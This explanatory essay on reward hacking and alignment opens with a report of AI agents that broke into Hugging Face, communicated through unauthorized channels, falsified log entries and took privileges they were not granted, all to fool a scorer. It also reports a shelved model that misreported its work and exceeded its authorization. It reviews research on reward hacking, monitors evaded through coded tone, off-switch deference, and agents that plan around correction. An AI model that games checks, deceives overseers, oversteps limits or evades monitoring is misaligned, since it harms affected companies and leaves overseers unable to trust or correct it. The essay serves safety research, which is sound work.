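OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research study the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents found an unauthorized way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

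The agents' main aim was to pass the test. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers needed for ExploitGym, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had used a forbidden method. They spent most of their later effort finding out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and they hoped Hugging Face's private data would help.

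Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer. About 60% seemed to have joined mainly because of it, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, classify these motives, and they didn't have time to check its work in detail.

The agents realized that what they were doing was unethical and outside their task, so, as with o3, the problem wasn't a lack of understanding. Their one important mistake was about the scorer, and it made them behave worse, because they attacked a company to get past a check that didn't exist.

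Some agents, however, did things that an agent pursuing only its own reward would have had no reason to do. Some gave up their chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Many of these expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, but one volunteered with a very large part of its computing budget left. Other agents shared what they had learned just before their own runs ended.

### What the rewards had taught

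Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the agents had learned to behave this way. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, suspected in early August that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was the main cause. Later that month, OpenAI published its own technical report, which partly supports his suspicion.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the experimental model for cheating. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, the provided tools couldn't do what the instructions asked, and the agent earned a reward by giving itself computer privileges it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. In one run, attempts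 to bypass the working environment's limits also increased.

OpenAI explains the cooperation similarly in its report. It had trained its models to work together through an approved tool. In rare cases, agents in training then began to communicate without the tool, and rewards reinforced this. The overall rate stayed fairly constant, but the more serious cases increased sharply. This resembles goal misgeneralization, since models that had usefully learned to help colleagues also helped strangers who were planning a break-in.

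This is the most direct evidence so far that rewards for cheating contributed to serious harm outside a laboratory. But it isn't an experiment, because OpenAI didn't train a second copy of the model without the faulty rewards. Some of the increase could therefore come from the model becoming more capable. OpenAI was also investigating itself, and Wijk and colleagues did not check its claims.

OpenAI lists several other causes, and they probably mattered as well:

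- No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.
- The agents could work for far longer than OpenAI's customers normally allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.
- Messages from other agents drew them away from their original task.
- The test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

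The last cause makes it harder to argue that rewards had given the model a fixed drive to cheat. The agents in ExploitGym ignored instructions telling them which method to use. But in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced the tendency to break into outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

The two investigations disagree slightly about whether the records are trustworthy. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify records of actions, but none affected what its graders or monitors saw. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and neither investigation found much sign that they wanted to fool people. But a person who relies on the same records could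 still be deceived.

People stopped the agents, but less quickly than OpenAI stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that testing continued after an alert in June. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public, and shut down the experimental model over the following days.

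### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them first.

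This looks like the result of training that rewarded finished tasks and gave too little weight to how the model finished them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* notes that the model was also less "lazy" than its predecessor, and quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the trade-off between respecting limits and persisting when a task gets hard. Rewarding a model for completing hard tasks encourages persistence, but it encourages respect for limits only if something in the training measures that too. But OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it announced the decision. Possible causes include faulty rewards, the examples the model imitated, and the way its instructions described its authority.

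## Which changes to the reward or the training remove the failures?

Developers can improve a faulty reward by penalizing the latest trick the model has found, collecting more comparisons or writing stricter tests. But a theorem from 2022 implies that with almost any imperfect reward, a higher score can still mean a worse result.

### How accurate does a reward have to be?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when it is safe to optimize a proxy, a reward that stands in for what people want. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. A learner that switches from one of these policies to the other can then earn more proxy reward while doing worse on the true reward.

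In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic.

| What the robot cleans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

If the owner rewards the bedroom too, the problem seems to disappear. The proxy still leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward.

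This works only if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Suppose it can also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads. On average, this policy earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen every time earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the coin toss gets a higher proxy reward even though the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

Something similar happens with nearly every proxy once policies can be stochastic, meaning they can choose at random. Suppose the same policy is best under both the proxy and the true reward, and the same policy is worst under both. A machine can follow the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. If a third policy scores the same as a mixture with a 70% chance of the best policy on the true reward, but only the same as a 40% mixture on the proxy, then a 55% mixture beats the third policy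 on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. To avoid every such reversal, each policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

The theorem still applies when the machine is limited to policies that earn a high proxy reward, or to policies that choose actions with almost no randomness. It stops applying when the machine has to choose from a finite list of policies. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which corrects the original statement, a useful unhackable proxy then exists unless the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation, all lie on one line. With only two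 policies, they always do. If one of the two earns more true reward, a proxy can only give it a higher, lower or equal reward, so no proxy can be both useful and different from the true reward.

But the proof builds the safe proxy from the true reward, which designers don't have. A language model also samples its words from a probability distribution, and nobody can reduce it to a short list of fixed policies.

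The other way to avoid these failures is to limit the optimization. Gao and colleagues' curves rose before they fell, so a developer who stops in time can keep most of the benefit of a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. They also admit that their definition of hackability may be too strict, because it can count a reward as hackable for overlooking excellent behavior. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so a reward that ignores such a solution does little harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as clearly too restrictive and proposes another.

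The theorem is most useful as a warning about rewards for narrow tasks. A reward for a clean kitchen is a proxy for everything the kitchen's owner cares about, and the two will almost always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

### Treating the reward as evidence

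A machine could also treat its reward as a clue to what its designers want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. It is a more practical relative of Dewey's value learner. The machine assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

P(designer writes this reward, given the true one) ∝ e^(β × V)

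V measures how good the resulting behavior would be in the training environment under the true reward, and β measures how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer writes "1 point for a smile" for the kitchen machine while imagining kitchens without drugs. The designer might want people to be well fed or might want them to smile by any means, and either wish would explain the written reward equally well. If the machine started with even odds, they stay even. Now a drug becomes available:

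| Action | Value if people want to be fed | Value if people want to smile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give the drug | −10 | 3 | −3.5 |

A good response to Yudkowsky's 15 labeled items is for the machine to recognize that training left the question open and not act as if only one answer could be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in small simulated landscapes whose designer had forgotten about lava, and a cautious agent avoided the lava.

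The result still depends on the prior. If the machine starts with a 95% probability that people want smiles by any means, the drug's expected value is 2.35, so the machine gives people the drug. A machine that ranks each action by its worst possible value would cook whatever the prior, but it would also reject many harmless new actions.

Assistance games extend the idea to a machine that works alongside a person. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used such a game in 2016 to study the off switch. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and is otherwise worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, while letting the person switch the machine off if the plan is bad is worth 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person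 knows whether the plan is good and the machine doesn't.

This reason to wait weakens if the person makes mistakes. With an error rate of e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the machine should wait only if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. If it is 95% sure the plan is good, that threshold falls to 5%. The machine therefore defers less as it becomes more confident, which is dangerous only if that confidence is unjustified. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that such a machine can ignore the off switch when its programmers have given it a wrong model of what people might want.

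That model is hard to get right. Someone who orders sweets every night may love sweets, or may want to be healthy and lack self-control. Both explanations fit every order, so observing more orders can't decide between them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either. The machine needs assumptions about how people fall short of their own goals, and if those assumptions are wrong, it will infer the wrong values. Its uncertainty protects people only if the correct explanation is among those it considers.

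### Keeping the feedback current

Hibbard's 2004 design dealt with errors by letting the recognizer keep learning. Developers now do something similar by collecting comparisons of a model's latest answers and using them to update the reward model. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that they did this about once a week while training an assistant.

There is good reason to think that collecting fresh human judgments during training helps. Christiano and colleagues' Pong player got stuck in endless rallies when people stopped judging new clips, and Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that fresh judgments postpone the point where quality starts to fall. They also focus people's effort on behavior the system has learned, so people don't have to imagine every trick in advance.

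*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more formal version. It compares the policy that maximizes the repaired reward with a reference policy, and guarantees that the repaired reward won't score the first higher if the true reward scores the second higher. This is much weaker than making the reward unhackable, but it addresses whether optimizing the repaired reward did more harm than good, which matters to a developer.

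But people can only correct what they notice. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual method "patching". In its hypothetical example, an agent learning to make money on a computer discovers that it can send out ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. The overseer's scanner recognizes the malicious code. If the overseer penalizes the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent might learn to stop sending ransomware, or it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

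### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues' own method doesn't require the overseer to recognize cheating. They call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses its action to increase

reward now + expected rewards later

while a MONA agent is trained to increase

reward now + the overseer's approval of this action

The overseer considers how useful the action is likely to be later, without waiting to see what happens. MONA trains the machine to pursue only immediate reward and leaves long-term judgment to the overseer, whereas Hibbard wanted the machine itself to weigh long-term consequences.

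In the earlier example of Hibbard's error, a patient machine spent ten unrewarded steps altering people to get higher rewards later. A MONA agent gains nothing from the later rewards, so even if it understands the whole plan, it has a reason to take the first step only if the overseer thinks that step is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, using the same rewards for both methods.

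| Task | How to cheat | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are too easy | Earned more reward but did badly on better tests | Earned less reward but did better on those tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary | Scored higher than is possible without using nationality | Scored about as well as is possible without it |
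| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera, then push in a second block | Learned to block the camera | Pushed in one block |

In the loan experiment, an applicant's finances indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality indicated it every time. A second language model read each summary the learner wrote and penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner almost never incurred the penalty, but it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then based its decision on the tone. Nobody had suggested using tone as a code for nationality. When the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, the learner still left them out and used the code.

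The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be very good. In the block-pushing task, when the experimenters added a lot of noise to the approval, agents still did well, although they needed to look somewhat further ahead. But the approval must not depend on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed the task, and the result determined the approval. The agent learned to use the tone of its summary to influence the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

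MONA prevents an AI from learning brilliant plans that people wouldn't understand, along with harmful ones. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged the move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because the harm those systems can do is still limited.

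MONA also does nothing about cheating in a single step. Writing a program that stores the expected test answers takes one step, and so does writing a flattering reply, so MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode. The agent still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of an action, which is what Wen and colleagues' models learned to do. The attack on Hugging Face, which took many steps, is closer to the kind of failure MONA addresses. But the language models in the MONA experiments took only two steps, and in the programming task the experimenters had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

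### Written principles and AI judges

People can't judge every step of every task, so developers also use language models as judges. In 2022 Bai and colleagues introduced constitutional AI, which uses a short list of written principles. The model first answers a request, criticizes its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. It is then trained to imitate the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and these choices are used to train a reward model. The model's choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it explained its objections instead of just evading questions.

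This method uses one machine's understanding of human language as part of another machine's reward. Barnett expected something similar of GPT-4's successors. The method also makes the standard easier to inspect, because anyone can read a list of principles, while the preferences of 40 contractors are scattered over thousands of comparisons.

But the principle affects the system only through the judge's score. The judge in the loan experiment was a language model with a clear instruction, and it failed because it looked for mentions of nationality while the learner used tone as a code. A better judge would catch that code but might miss a subtler one. The results for constitutional AI cover harmful answers in conversation, where the judge can read everything that matters. They don't show that an AI judge can supervise an agent whose actions have effects the judge never sees.

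### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, want to move in nearly the opposite direction from MONA. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that an agent can't discover anything its raters don't appreciate if they judge its actions in advance. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what the actions lead to. For example, someone would eat a cake and report whether it was tasty, instead of an expert judging the recipe. The agents would keep learning from such results for years.

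In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a neural network would compute the reward by selecting and combining signals according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Users would also report their satisfaction, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization at two levels, with user feedback at the top level and signals from the world at the lower one.

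Silver and Sutton don't cite Hibbard, but their proposal resembles his 2001 design plus the continually learning recognizer from his 2004 revision. They use heart rates and exam results rather than faces and voices, and they fit the reward to one user's goal rather than everybody's happiness. They leave out his rules for combining people's interests, such as giving unhappiness more weight, so an agent that served its user while harming a neighbor could earn a perfect score.

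They acknowledge that autonomous agents with long-term goals would increase some risks, because people would have fewer chances to intervene. But they also expect some safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behavior was causing distress and change what it was doing. If a reward for making paperclips turned out to be a mistake, it could be changed in response to people's concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

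Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on the alignment of this kind of agent, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in the way "The Era of Experience" describes, but he expects the paper's plan to produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates only while doing so serves its interests. In his examples, a fitness agent could force its user to exercise forever on pain of death, attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. The last two closely match Yudkowsky's mannequins and blissful drug of 2003.

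Silver and Sutton would answer that the user's dissatisfaction corrects the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works now and will keep working for a while. Developers train an agent, see what it does, change the reward and try again. But a sufficiently good planner will anticipate its developers' corrections and plan around them, as it would any other obstacle. It may behave well until the developers can no longer change it.

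He also doubts that a good reward would be enough. Such an agent plans using its own learned estimate of what is valuable, and the reward corrects this estimate only after the agent has acted. If the agent plans to copy itself to another computer, the correction will come too late. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though their brains would reward them for taking it, and some take medicine that blocks the reward. This is admirable in people, but it means that an agent may likewise change its reward to suit its present values.

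An agent trained this way could be callous even though chatbots are mostly pleasant. Byrnes thinks chatbots get their manners from the human writing they learned to continue, and he accepts their kindness as some evidence of good character. An agent that learned almost everything from rewards wouldn't pick up manners this way. Seeing someone wait in line for ice cream would teach it how to get ice cream, but wouldn't make it want to respect the line.

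This is a good reason not to extrapolate from chatbots to Silver and Sutton's agents, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain about agents that nobody has built and that might well start from a language model. Byrnes still has the better argument on whether the proposal solves alignment. User satisfaction is the highest standard in the design, and Hibbard withdrew his proposal because a machine with enough time could raise satisfaction by changing the people who report it. An agent that learns from one user for years has that time.

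Byrnes expects such failures to become common again as reinforcement learning grows in importance, partly because reward functions "are written in code, not in natural language" (*Foom & Doom 2*, 2025). He also thinks that using AI to help supervise AI is unlikely to solve the problem. But code can call a language model to evaluate outputs, as constitutional AI already does. His objection must therefore be that the model would fail as a judge of a much more capable learner, and the loan experiment gives some support to that.

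### Rewarding thoughts

In another essay of 2025, Byrnes called a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what a system does and what happens as a result. He argued that such rewards tend to teach scheming. Suppose a successful lie earns the kitchen machine 1 point and a lie that people detect costs it 5. If q is the chance of detection, a lie is worth

(1 − q) − 5q = 1 − 6q

which is positive when q is below about 17%. If people detect most lies, the machine will usually tell the truth. But if it can estimate q, the policy with the highest reward is to lie whenever detection is unlikely enough, however large the penalty.

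A reward that depended on the machine's thoughts could penalize the intention to deceive, even when the lie would have succeeded. Byrnes thinks something like this happens in people, who can feel guilty about things nobody else will discover. Hibbard's model-based utility functions also depended on the agent's internal state, but they used its beliefs about the world instead of its motives.

The relevant thoughts are hard to recognize. A detector of deceptive intentions is another proxy, and training against it may teach the machine to think in ways the detector misses. This is why OpenAI avoided training GPT-5.6 Sol on its written reasoning. Byrnes hopes to learn from the part of the human brain's reward system that makes kindness feel good, but he says nobody knows how that part works and that he has no good plan yet.

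### Which failures have the tests covered?

Researchers have tested these changes on quite different failures, so success with one says little about the others.

| Change | Failure in the tests | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the reward | Harm from something the designer forgot | Agents in small simulated landscapes |
| Fresh human comparisons | Exploiting an outdated reward model | Simulated robots and game players |
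| MONA | Cheating that takes more than one step | A language model that took two steps, and a block-pushing agent |
| Written principles | Harmful answers | Conversational assistants |
| Inoculation prompting | The spread from cheating to sabotage | A language model trained on programming tasks |
| Grounded rewards that users adjust | None | A proposal only |
| Rewards that depend on thoughts | None | A proposal only |

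By 2026, language models were searching for new training methods themselves. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an automated agent that trains other models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training). Anthropic later reported that AI agents had done better than human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. That problem matters for supervising machines more capable than people.

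The broadest study followed in August. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time. They shared their results and went on for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored every attempt by the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

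gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model's honesty score rises from 60% to 90%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. For each failure, the agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and the overall score fell to zero if any benchmark did not improve. The agents couldn't see the test questions, copy the behavior of a stronger model, or make the trained model significantly worse at general tasks.

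For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke those failures. When the agents could improve only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize. A single benchmark is a poor proxy, as Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests, and several different benchmarks together are harder to exploit.

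According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers could each spend up to eight hours on a proposal but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct comparison.

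The agents' success is still good evidence that training can reduce a failure once people can measure it reliably. The reward-hacking and sycophancy experiments used one model with about 2 billion parameters, and the deception experiment used another of similar size. Chen and colleagues also reduced all ten failures together in a model with 72 billion parameters. They chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and they distinguish these from problems where people's own judgment is unreliable. None of the ten is the slow alteration of people that Hibbard described in 2012.

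Developers also have to know that a failure exists before they can measure it. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found no single cause. It did find that biased reasoning had become less common in its production models over time, and suspected that better training environments were responsible. But its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misconduct this severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.
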